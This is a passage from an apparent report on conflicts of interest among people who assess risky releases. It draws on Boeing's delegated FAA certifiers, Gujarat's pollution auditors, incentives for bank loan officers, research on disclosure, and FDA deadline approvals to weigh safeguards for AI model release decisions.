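Aviation has evidence from routine work as well as from accident inquiries, which leave out flights that landed safely. Boeing employees certify much of the company's work on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has penalised Boeing in three cases for pressuring these employees, and hundreds of them have answered a survey about pressure.

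### Paid by Boeing, working for the FAA

Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees to approve designs, witness tests, inspect aircraft and issue certificates in the FAA's name. Boeing has had this authority since 2009, and its unit has more than 1,000 members, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a 2024 report required by Congress. While doing this work, the members must follow FAA policy and are legally distinct from Boeing. In the invented AI company, an assessor in this position would owe a duty to a government regulator while drawing a salary from the company.

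Boeing recruits and pays the certifiers. The panel found that a certifying engineer's company supervisor controls the engineer's pay and career, and takes part in the yearly audit of the engineer's work for the FAA. Boeing also ranks certifiers for temporary lay-offs and can change their assignments. The FAA can take back any authority it has delegated to Boeing, but it does not set the certifiers' pay. A delegated certifier usually meets only one of the four conditions for independence, which is good access to information. An FAA inspector meets the other three but may know the aircraft less well, rather like the independent but poorly informed assessor in the earlier table.

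The FAA delegates because it lacks the staff to do everything itself. In mid-2018 Boeing was raising production of the 737 MAX from 47 aircraft a month to 52. At that rate, this model alone needs more than 600 airworthiness certificates a year, each confirming that one aircraft is safe to operate. New designs also need engineers who understand them almost as well as their designers do, and the panel heard that the FAA, like Boeing, was struggling to replace experienced staff who left. Congress first allowed delegation in the 1920s.

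### What Boeing's certifiers reported in 2016

In November 2016, at the height of the work to certify the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its delegated certifiers, and a whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. Of the more than 520 people who answered, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Of that 39 per cent, 80 per cent had perceived it more than once. A Reuters report in Claims Journal puts the sample at 523 and gives the survey's wording as "potential undue pressure", such as bullying or coercion. Those figures imply that about 204 people perceived pressure, about 163 of them at least twice, for a minimum of about 367 incidents.

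In their comments, the certifiers linked this pressure to schedules, but also to heavy workloads and the confusion of having two roles. An engineer might help develop a proposal as a Boeing expert and then have to approve it for the FAA.

Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97 per cent of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. If that is right, and 39 per cent had felt pressure, then at least 36 per cent had felt pressure and knew how to report it. They might still have had good reason not to report it, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting. Muilenburg also said that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. John Hamilton, then Boeing's chief engineer, testified that the company trained managers in how to treat certifiers, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's follow-up and agreed with it.

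Certifiers could have interpreted "potential" differently. One might count a manager who asked twice when an inspection would finish, while another might count only threats. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, called the result alarming but gave no figure for how often certifiers under pressure had approved something they would otherwise have refused. The survey is good evidence that many certifiers felt pressure, but weak evidence of how it affected their decisions.

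### A light at seat 50

In 2020 the FAA proposed fines of more than $1.25 million over events at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina. According to a Seattle Times article in the Anchorage Daily News about the FAA's letters, from November 2017 to July 2019 certifiers at the factory reported to managers whom the FAA had not approved to oversee them. Between September 2018 and May 2019, at least four senior managers, including the vice-president of 787 operations and the director of deliveries, harassed inspectors to make them work faster. They waited outside aircraft to see how long inspections took, and threatened to have the inspectors replaced. After one manager in the programme filed a report of undue pressure, the senior managers declined to interview that person for a promotion.

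The episode described in most detail happened on 26 February 2020, when the 737 MAX had been grounded for almost a year and Boeing was under close scrutiny. Managers had set a 4 p.m. deadline to deliver a 787 to United Airlines. An inspector found several faults, including a broken light at seat 50. Boeing's mechanics worked on them and declared the aircraft ready soon after noon, but the light still didn't work. The director of the delivery centre texted and called a manager in the certification unit to stress the deadline, and told the inspector to stand by while a technician from Safran, the light's supplier, fitted a new one.

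The technician fitted the light and stamped the problem as resolved, and Boeing accepted the work. By then, at least four senior managers had come to the aircraft. The unit's manager found that the technician had worked without drawings or installation instructions, which the inspector needed to see before signing. One of the senior managers became agitated and said loudly that there were no instructions. The inspectors still refused to sign, but gave their approval later that day after the matter was properly resolved, and United took the aircraft. The FAA concluded that the technician's entry in the records was false.

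A cabin light is a minor matter, and the managers may have pushed hard because they saw it that way, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would have treated a cracked wing part. But an inspector who accepts undocumented work on a light has no principled reason to refuse it on a vital part. Moore and colleagues' imagined auditor also began with a borderline case.

According to the FAA, the certifiers did their duty in every incident it cited and ensured that each aircraft was safe before they issued a certificate. Boeing said the allegations had been "appropriately reported, investigated, and disclosed to the FAA", and it had taken corrective action. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation about undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020. The March letter came at most five weeks after the United delivery, so it may have concerned that aircraft.

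The FAA (2021) announced in February that Boeing had settled both cases for $1.21 million. Boeing also had to pay $5.4 million under a 2015 agreement to improve its compliance with FAA rules, because it had missed some of its targets and the FAA found that some managers had not given compliance enough priority. Boeing had already paid $12 million when it signed that agreement, but this larger penalty did not prevent the events in South Carolina.

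### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both crashes. It could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could activate repeatedly.

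Boeing had assessed this danger. An internal Boeing document, published in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record, describes simulator tests in which pilots typically reacted to an unwanted activation in about four seconds. When the reaction took more than ten seconds, the result was catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless rated unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. As with the burning battery in the military example, a judgement about severity determined how much scrutiny the hazard received. Because of the "major" rating, Boeing did not examine these failures in its system safety assessment, a further stage of analysis. It also did not simulate several failures happening together.

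In preliminary findings published in March 2020, a year after the second crash, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) accused Boeing of withholding what it knew about the ten-second limit. Its final report notes that the FAA first had a full, clear picture of MCAS in January 2019, three months after the first crash. The Department of Transportation's inspector general (OIG) gave a milder account in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing models and that communication gaps had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. An unfinished FAA review also found that Boeing had complied with the rules on what it had to share. The FAA's engineers lacked important information, whether because Boeing concealed it or because the process failed to bring it out.

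Missing information and pressure on certifiers need different remedies. Complete job security would not have stopped an FAA engineer from approving MCAS if the documents described it as a modest hazard, and requiring Boeing to send the FAA more documents will not embolden a certifier who fears losing a promotion. Delegated certifiers work inside the company and may have known things that the FAA did not. The committee listed their conflicts of interest as a separate problem from concealment.

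Factory workers were under a lot of pressure, but the crashes are also poor evidence about its effects. In June 2018 Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 plant, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers under schedule pressure were bypassing established processes. He asked Boeing to stop the production line, and Boeing neither stopped nor slowed it. But the committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash.

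### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer selects as certifiers of large airliners. The law bars the manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with the certifiers' work and gives certifiers direct access to FAA staff. It also lets the FAA impose larger penalties for undue pressure. To address the other problem, missing information, it requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

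These measures give the regulator a say in appointments and let certifiers bypass their managers, but Boeing still decides certifiers' pay and promotion. Two months after the law passed, the inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that certifiers were adequately independent. Boeing separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and business units in 2021, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise certifiers.

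The expert panel examined the results for a year, ending in February 2024. Its members, who came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other bodies, interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. They found that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that Boeing could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. Some certifiers reported that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for. Some engineers still answered to their old supervisors, despite the new organisation chart.

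The panel also asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working, but Boeing did not supply any. Employees doubted that the company's reporting system was anonymous, and managers could end up investigating complaints from their own staff. Executives had a small financial reason to care whether the reforms worked, because product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of their annual bonus for 2022.

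Two of the panel's findings suggest that shielding certifiers from Boeing has both drawbacks and limits. Some certifiers and other engineers had become reluctant to talk to each other about compliance because a heated conversation might look like interference. A ban on interference can therefore deprive certifiers of some of the inside knowledge that justifies delegating to them. FAA staff also described cases where FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the certifiers and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. Direct access to the FAA helps a certifier less if the FAA's managers side with the company.

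The interviews were not a random sample, and some employees mentioned a briefing from Boeing's lawyers beforehand. The panel could therefore show that retaliation remained possible and that some people believed they had suffered it, but not how common retaliation was. According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for the Design* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. One was to consider removing company supervisors from the yearly audit of certifying engineers.

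### Did the system work in the 2025 case?

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of these, a Boeing employee outside the certification unit pressed a certifier to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the certifier had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

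The law had banned interference by supervisors about three years earlier, so it failed to prevent this incident if the employee who applied the pressure was a supervisor, which the FAA did not specify. The certifier refused at first, but the FAA has not announced whether the certifier kept refusing under pressure, or how the agency learned of the incident. If the certifier kept refusing and reported the pressure, the protections may have helped. But the FAA was also investigating the factory closely after 5 January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. Its inspectors might have discovered a case that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

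The certifier was probably not the last person to check the aircraft, because the FAA itself had issued every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate since 2019. Over the same six months, Boeing presented two unairworthy aircraft to the FAA for certificates, so evidently there were still faults to be found in a second check by people with no delivery target.

Known cases also overstate how often certifiers resist pressure. A refusal starts a dispute that somebody may report, but if the certifier gives in and signs the approval, neither person has much reason to mention the pressure. The 2016 survey implied at least 367 incidents, many of them perhaps minor, whereas the public penalties since 2020 cover three cases. The 2025 case is better evidence that pressure continued than that certifiers usually resist it.

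The penalty may not deter much. It was the legal maximum, even though it covered hundreds of quality violations as well as the interference. Boeing paid it in full in January 2026, but the payment became public only when Reuters reported it in September, according to Air Data News (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal had argued that Boeing could absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. When the FAA proposed the fine, Boeing promised to keep strengthening its safety culture and accountability, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

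### Alternating weeks

Two weeks after proposing the fine, the FAA (2025) gave Boeing back part of its authority. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) then let Boeing certify all of them from 20 July 2026, because it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in eight months of data, whoever issued the certificates. This let FAA inspectors spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they might prevent faults.

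Alternating weeks make a fairer comparison than most in this field because both groups judged similar aircraft from the same factories in the same months. If Boeing's certifiers had been approving aircraft too easily, they should have recorded fewer problems than the FAA did. But everyone knew whose week it was, so managers may have avoided pressuring certifiers while Boeing was trying to win back its authority, or may have held doubtful aircraft for a Boeing week. If they held doubtful aircraft, Boeing's certifiers should have found more problems than the FAA, and equal numbers would suggest leniency.

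Serious defects are also rare. If one aircraft in 500 has one and each side certifies 200 aircraft, there is about a 45 per cent chance that neither side receives a defective one. The FAA published no counts with its decision. It could test for leniency by inspecting a random sample of the aircraft that Boeing's certifiers have cleared, without revealing its choices beforehand. Experiments on auditors paid by the companies they audit have used repeat inspections of this kind.

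## Experiments on auditors and loan officers

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and reported the readings to the state regulator. For 2009 and 2010, the regulator let economists randomly pick about half of 473 plants and change these terms for them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares what the auditors reported with what the plants emitted.

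### Auditors the factory could not choose

Under the old system's formal safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

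The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the treated plants. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings by visiting the plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the fund tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also back-checked some untreated plants, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen.

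At the untreated plants, auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit. For airborne particles, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Auditors reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the limit, whereas 59 per cent were over it in the back-checks.

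The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, but the back-checks did not. Both would have clustered there if plants had saved money by cleaning their smoke only as far as the law required. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because inventing a reading just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a very low one. The regulator therefore could not use the auditors' reports to identify either the best plants or the worst.

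Across all pollutants, auditors at untreated plants falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new terms cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants that could not choose them, so the improvement did not come from replacing worse auditors with better ones. Some false reporting continued at treated plants, where 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

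The effect on pollution is less certain. Average pollution at treated plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary, almost entirely because of a fall in water pollution. A few extremely dirty untreated plants account for much of the difference, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

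Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. The experiment made auditors report more honestly but did not change the regulator, and honest reports changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was willing to act.

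### Why the parts of the reform cannot be separated

Every treated plant got the random assignment, the central fund and the back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each measure separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business even with a central fund. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher pay without measuring properly. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

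There is limited evidence about the effect of each part of the treatment. Readings at treated plants drifted downwards during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Readings at untreated plants showed no comparable jump. But all the treated plants' auditors started receiving accuracy pay at the same time, so something else that changed for them that season could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that audit firms became more accurate at untreated plants after a recent back-check.

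With a back-check rate of 20 per cent, an auditor who falsifies many reports will probably have at least one of them checked. If checks fall independently, an auditor who falsifies one report has an 80 per cent chance of escaping a check, while one who falsifies ten has about an 11 per cent chance. The deterrent also depends on the checkers staying honest, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

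### Loan officers paid by volume

Unlike the Gujarat auditors, who reported to a regulator, a bank's loan officer both assesses a risk and helps to approve it. In a 2005 trial, a large American bank cut the fixed salary of about half of its small-business loan officers in New England by 20 per cent and offered them a bonus based on the value and number of their loans and the speed of their decisions. The other officers kept a fixed salary. *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) compares the two groups using more than 30,000 applications from 2004 and 2005.

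The bank assigned officers to groups according to which of two personnel computer systems, left over from a merger, they were in. This assignment was not random, but the two groups had handled similar applications and made similar decisions in 2004, so the results below are unlikely to reflect an earlier difference between them.

Officers on volume pay made 31 per cent more loans, and their loans were 15 per cent larger. The default rate rose by between 24 and 28 per cent, depending on the calculation. The bank had wanted the officers to find new customers, but Agarwal and Ben-David detected no significant increase in the number or quality of applications. The officers mostly approved more of the applications they would have received anyway.

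The higher estimate is that the default rate rose by 1.2 percentage points from 4.3 per cent. At those rates, a bank that increased its loans from 1,000 to 1,310 would see defaults rise from 43 to 72. If all 29 extra defaults came from the 310 extra loans, about 9 per cent of those loans failed, more than twice the old rate. The true figure is probably lower, because lending larger amounts to the same customers also contributed to the defaults. Still, the average across all loans understates how poor the additional approvals were.

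The approved loans looked no riskier on paper than before, with about the same credit scores, officer risk ratings and interest rates. Officers had always combined hard information, such as credit scores, with soft information, such as doubts raised by interviewing the customer. Under volume pay, the weight of credit scores in approvals nearly doubled, while the weight of the officers' own ratings fell by about two-thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that officers ignored bad impressions when the paperwork was good enough. They could not observe those impressions, so their evidence is that loans that looked equally safe on paper defaulted more often.

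Officers also used their discretion to approve more than the customer had requested in 17 per cent of loans, compared with about 3.5 per cent under a fixed salary. The bank's statistical link between applicants' details and defaults became unreliable for these unusually large loans, because it was based on decisions made under a fixed salary and the officers now had a reason to decide differently.

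The bank had two safeguards. Officers lost their bonus if reviewers found more than 5 per cent of their approvals unsatisfactory. If the reviewers relied mainly on the paperwork, they would have missed the problem, because the paperwork looked fine. A committee that included the branch manager also had to decide on each loan. The manager had roughly the right incentives, with a career that depended on good credit decisions and not on the officers' bonuses, but would often have relied on the officer's account of the customer. This fits the earlier point that an independent approver cannot correct for pressure on the assessor.

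An early draft, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), reported that loans made at the end of the month were more likely to be poor. The end of the month would be a close parallel to a launch date, but the main text of the revised version omits this result, so the result deserves little weight.

### The same loan files under different pay

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, had more direct control over the decisions. They recruited about 200 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience, and asked them to judge real applications from small businesses. A lender had already processed them, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. In each session, an officer judged six files under a randomly assigned pay scheme. Four files came from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted,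 and one from an applicant the lender had rejected.

The table gives the payment for each decision in rupees and the results before statistical adjustment.

| Pay scheme | Approve a loan that is repaid | Approve a loan that defaults | Decline | Applications approved | Defaulting loans correctly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild reward for good loans | 20 | 0 | 10 | 72% | 28% |
| Strong reward and penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 | 69% | 39% |
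| Volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | 84% | 19% |

Under the mild scheme, an officer who cared only about money would approve any loan with less than a 50 per cent chance of default. That threshold would fall to 33 per cent under the strong scheme, and under volume pay the officer would approve everything. Real officers on volume pay still refused 16 per cent of applications, giving up 20 rupees each time, so professional habit or concern for their reputation restrained them. But even under the strong penalty, these experienced officers approved most of the loans that later defaulted. Better incentives helped, but they could not make up for information that was missing from the file or that the officers failed to recognise.

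The strong scheme also led officers to read more sections of each file, especially in sessions where they had to pay for the extra sections. Volume pay did not significantly reduce how much they read, so laziness alone does not explain the additional approvals. Individual differences were larger than the effect of pay. Among officers on the mild scheme, one at the 75th percentile of diligence read 45 per cent more than one at the 25th, while moving to the strong scheme raised reading by 23 per cent. Choosing a conscientious assessor may therefore matter at least as much as designing the right bonus.

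When loan officers had to buy information, the strong incentive scheme led them to buy significantly more of it if they were paid immediately, but not if they received the same money three months later. The weaker effect of delayed pay is a problem for any plan to discipline release approvers by tying their pay to how their decisions turn out, because harm from a release may take much longer than three months to appear.

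### Biased reports and biased beliefs

Cole and colleagues also asked the officers to rate the risk of each application. The ratings did not affect anyone's pay, and the researchers told the officers that staff would never review them, so an officer who knowingly approved bad loans for money could still have rated them honestly. Officers paid by volume rated applications about 0.15 standard deviations safer, which suggests that the money changed their opinions as well as their decisions. But the effect disappears when the analysis adjusts for which officer rated which file. The paper's introduction mentions inflation of up to 0.3 standard deviations, twice what its main results show. The experiment is only weak evidence that the officers came to believe the loans were safer.

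A 2010 laboratory study by Moore and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Participants were affiliated with a party that had a stake in the answer, as an auditor is with a client. This affiliation biased their private judgements in the same way as their public ones. It biased even the judgements for which the researchers rewarded objectivity. The researchers concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

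The Gujarat results seem to conflict with this, because changing the auditors' incentives removed most of the false reports. Duflo and colleagues present their experiment partly as a test of the claim that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial. But a Gujarat auditor who wrote down a reading without taking one knew it was false. Back-checks and accuracy pay can stop such fabrication, but they may do less when an assessor has honest measurements and must judge how worrying they are, which is closer to the laboratory task. Random assignment also removed much of the tie between auditor and client, so the experiment does not show that accuracy pay would work on an assessor who still depends on the client.

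Release assessments involve both measurement and judgement. A second assessor can repeat a measurement of how many attacks succeeded, but could disagree in good faith with the judgement that a patient attacker could probably get useful help.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

An easier remedy is to disclose the conflict of interest without removing it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, note that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can backfire, because people who learned of an adviser's conflict did not discount the advice enough, and the disclosure could lead the adviser to exaggerate more.

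Suppose the true chance of harm from a release is 20 per cent. An assessor with an undisclosed interest in the launch reports 12 per cent, and the approver believes it. If the company discloses the interest, the assessor might report 5 per cent, and the approver might add 3 points to allow for bias. The approver's estimate is then 8 per cent, which is further from the truth than 12 per cent. An approver who releases models only when the chance of harm is below 10 per cent would approve this one only if the interest was disclosed.

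*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) used later experiments to examine two reasons the assessor might exaggerate more. The first is strategic, as an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice can exaggerate to compensate. The second is moral licensing, the feeling that exaggerating is acceptable once the listener has been warned, which could lead an adviser to exaggerate without any plan to deceive.

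Researchers have since disagreed about how general this finding is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experimental results conflict and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may limit the harm. But they argue that disclosure tends to succeed in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Cain helped produce the original finding, so is not a neutral judge, but the objection is reasonable because experts with conflicts of interest rarely appear to be lying.

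Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tested disclosure among advisers with reputations to protect. The advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins and gained if a client overvalued a particular jar. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the conflict of interest worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. An assessor inside a company has no such competition, because the approver cannot easily ask someone else.

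These results do not justify hiding a conflict, because an approver who knows that the assessor holds shares in the company can ask for the test logs or a second opinion, which is better than guessing how many points to add. The danger is that a company discloses the shares and then treats the problem as solved.

### Who the assessor answers to

Companies often promise accountability as another remedy. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in 1999 that having to justify a judgement improves it only under certain conditions. Moore and colleagues suggested in their 2006 article on auditors that one condition is that the assessor cannot guess what answer the audience wants.

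The field experiments suggest that the effect of a review also depends on what the reviewer checks. Colleges checked the Gujarat auditors' work by returning to the chimney and measuring again. The American loan officers' work was also reviewed, but this did not prevent the rise in defaults. When reviewers check only the file, an assessor can be rewarded for writing a better file. To test the judgement itself, reviewers need evidence from the original source, such as a fresh measurement or another interview with the customer.

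### From thousands of loans to a few releases

The auditors in Gujarat filed more than 13,000 readings over two years, and the colleges could usually find the correct reading within weeks. The American bank's risk managers checked defaults every month. By early 2006 they had noticed the increase in defaults and recommended that the bank stop paying officers by loan volume, and the bank returned all its officers to fixed salaries. The bank corrected the bad incentive within about a year because its mistakes were frequent and easy to count.

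An AI developer could not learn this way from its most serious mistakes. A bank needs about 5,000 loans under each pay scheme to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in defaults from 4.3 to 5.5 per cent at the usual standard of statistical significance. A company that released 20 models a year would take 250 years to release 5,000. Successive models also differ far more than successive loans to small businesses, so even a long record would be hard to interpret.

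Paying assessors for accuracy has the same difficulty when the harm is rare. Suppose one assessor says a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, another says 1 in 100, and the second is right. In 99 cases out of 100 nothing happens, and the first assessor looks at least as accurate. A bonus for every release that avoids disaster would nearly always go to both, and would give the first no reason to assess releases more carefully.

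Back-checks transfer better, because even a company that makes few releases can have thousands of test results for each one. If checkers picked one release in five at random, a company that makes four a year would have a 41 per cent chance of going a year without a check. Repeating a random fifth of the tests in every release would expose invented or selectively reported results each time. It would not expose a missing test, such as the long session that nobody ran, unless the checker could also choose new tests.

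Random assignment requires many assessors who can do the same work. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms measuring standard pollutants with standard equipment. Far fewer people can judge whether a new AI model might help a patient attacker, and many of them work for the developers or hope to. Even if a company can't choose its assessor, an assessor from a small pool may expect to deal with that company again, perhaps as an employer.

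## Statistical studies of drug deadlines and bank risk managers

Drug approval resembles AI model release more closely than small-business lending does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives only 100 to 150 applications for new drugs a year, and the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. FDA reviewers have worked to deadlines since the 1990s, so researchers can compare drugs approved just before a deadline with the rest.

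### The review clock

Congress introduced the deadlines because critics thought the FDA was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on staff, and in return the agency aims to review nine in ten applications on time. The deadline is six months for a priority drug, usually one that improves on existing treatments. For a standard drug, it was 12 months until 1997 and 10 months after that. If the FDA misses its goals, it risks losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. Once a drug is late, it no longer counts towards the year's goal, so reviewers have less reason to hurry.

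*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, the monthly approval rate among priority drugs still under review was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the law, the rate in the sixth month was unusually low. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did, which is strong evidence that the deadline causes approvals to bunch.

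### Were the last-minute approvals less safe?

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, challenged the finding in the same journal, using different data.

Carpenter returned to the question in the 2012 paper, which covers a longer period and adds new statistical checks. The paper examines 337 drugs approved under the deadlines and compares those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. The comparison adjusts for the disease, priority status, year, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. The ranges in the table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

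| Later event | Late approvals compared with others | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning, the gravest kind on a label | Odds 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued | Odds 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

If 5 per cent of the other drugs later received a boxed warning, the first estimate implies that about 15 per cent of the late approvals did. The range is 6 to 31 per cent, so even if the effect is real, its size is very uncertain.

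Two studies from 2017 disagree about whether drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline have more safety problems. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database to study more than 200 drugs, of which 11 were later withdrawn and 30 received boxed warnings. Two of the officials who had replied in 2008 co-wrote it. Closeness to the deadline predicted neither outcome, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that a study in the medical journal JAMA followed 222 drugs for a median of 11.7 years and found significantly more safety problems after near-deadline approval.

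The FDA's null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because boxed warnings and withdrawals are rare. Suppose reviewers approved half of 200 drugs near the deadline, and this doubled the risk of a boxed warning. With 30 warnings in total, a study would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. With 11 withdrawals and the same doubling of risk, the chance would be about one in five. The JAMA study had a better chance of finding an effect because it counted 123 events, partly by including FDA safety communications and biological drugs.

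### Harder files or hurried reviewers

A reviewer who finds no problems in a drug's file can finish early, while one who finds a worrying liver test will ask for more data and finish closer to the deadline. Approvals just before the deadline would then include more dangerous drugs even if nobody rushed. Suppose every reviewer takes the same care, and that 60 of 100 drugs are straightforward, with a 5 per cent chance of a later warning, while 40 are difficult, with a 15 per cent chance. If reviewers approve 15 of the straightforward drugs and 30 of the difficult ones just before the deadline, 11.7 per cent of those approvals will receive a warning, compared with 6.8 per cent of the others. The odds of a warning are 1.8 times as high for the approvals just before the deadline.

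Adjusting for disease and novelty removes some of this problem, but researchers can't see how worrying a file looked to its reviewer. Carpenter and colleagues therefore also compared late approvals with drugs approved after a similar time before the 1992 law, when there was no deadline. The late approvals still had more problems. This test is better but still imperfect, because reviews took 33 months on average in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, so a drug approved in 12 months then was probably an unusually easy case.

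There is also some evidence of what reviewers skip. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees on fewer drugs after the deadlines took effect. Within the deadline years, late approvals also seemed to get less outside advice, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two models. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about rushing to finish drug labels at the end of a review. Hurried labels could explain many of the later warnings even if the FDA was right to approve the drugs. Similarly, someone approving an AI model could be right to launch it but have no time to work out which customers should get it first.

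Schick and colleagues concluded instead that reviewers could not have foreseen these safety problems from the data they had. If so, more time would not have helped. But they tested features that are easy to count, such as the size of the clinical trials. Such a study would not detect reviewers who ignored their own doubts about a drug, as the American loan officers paid by loan volume apparently ignored their doubts about customers.

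### Approvals before the holidays

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied 3,312 American drug applications and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. They used the fact that the end of December can fall at any stage of a review, while a deadline based on the submission date always falls late, when the difficult files are still open.

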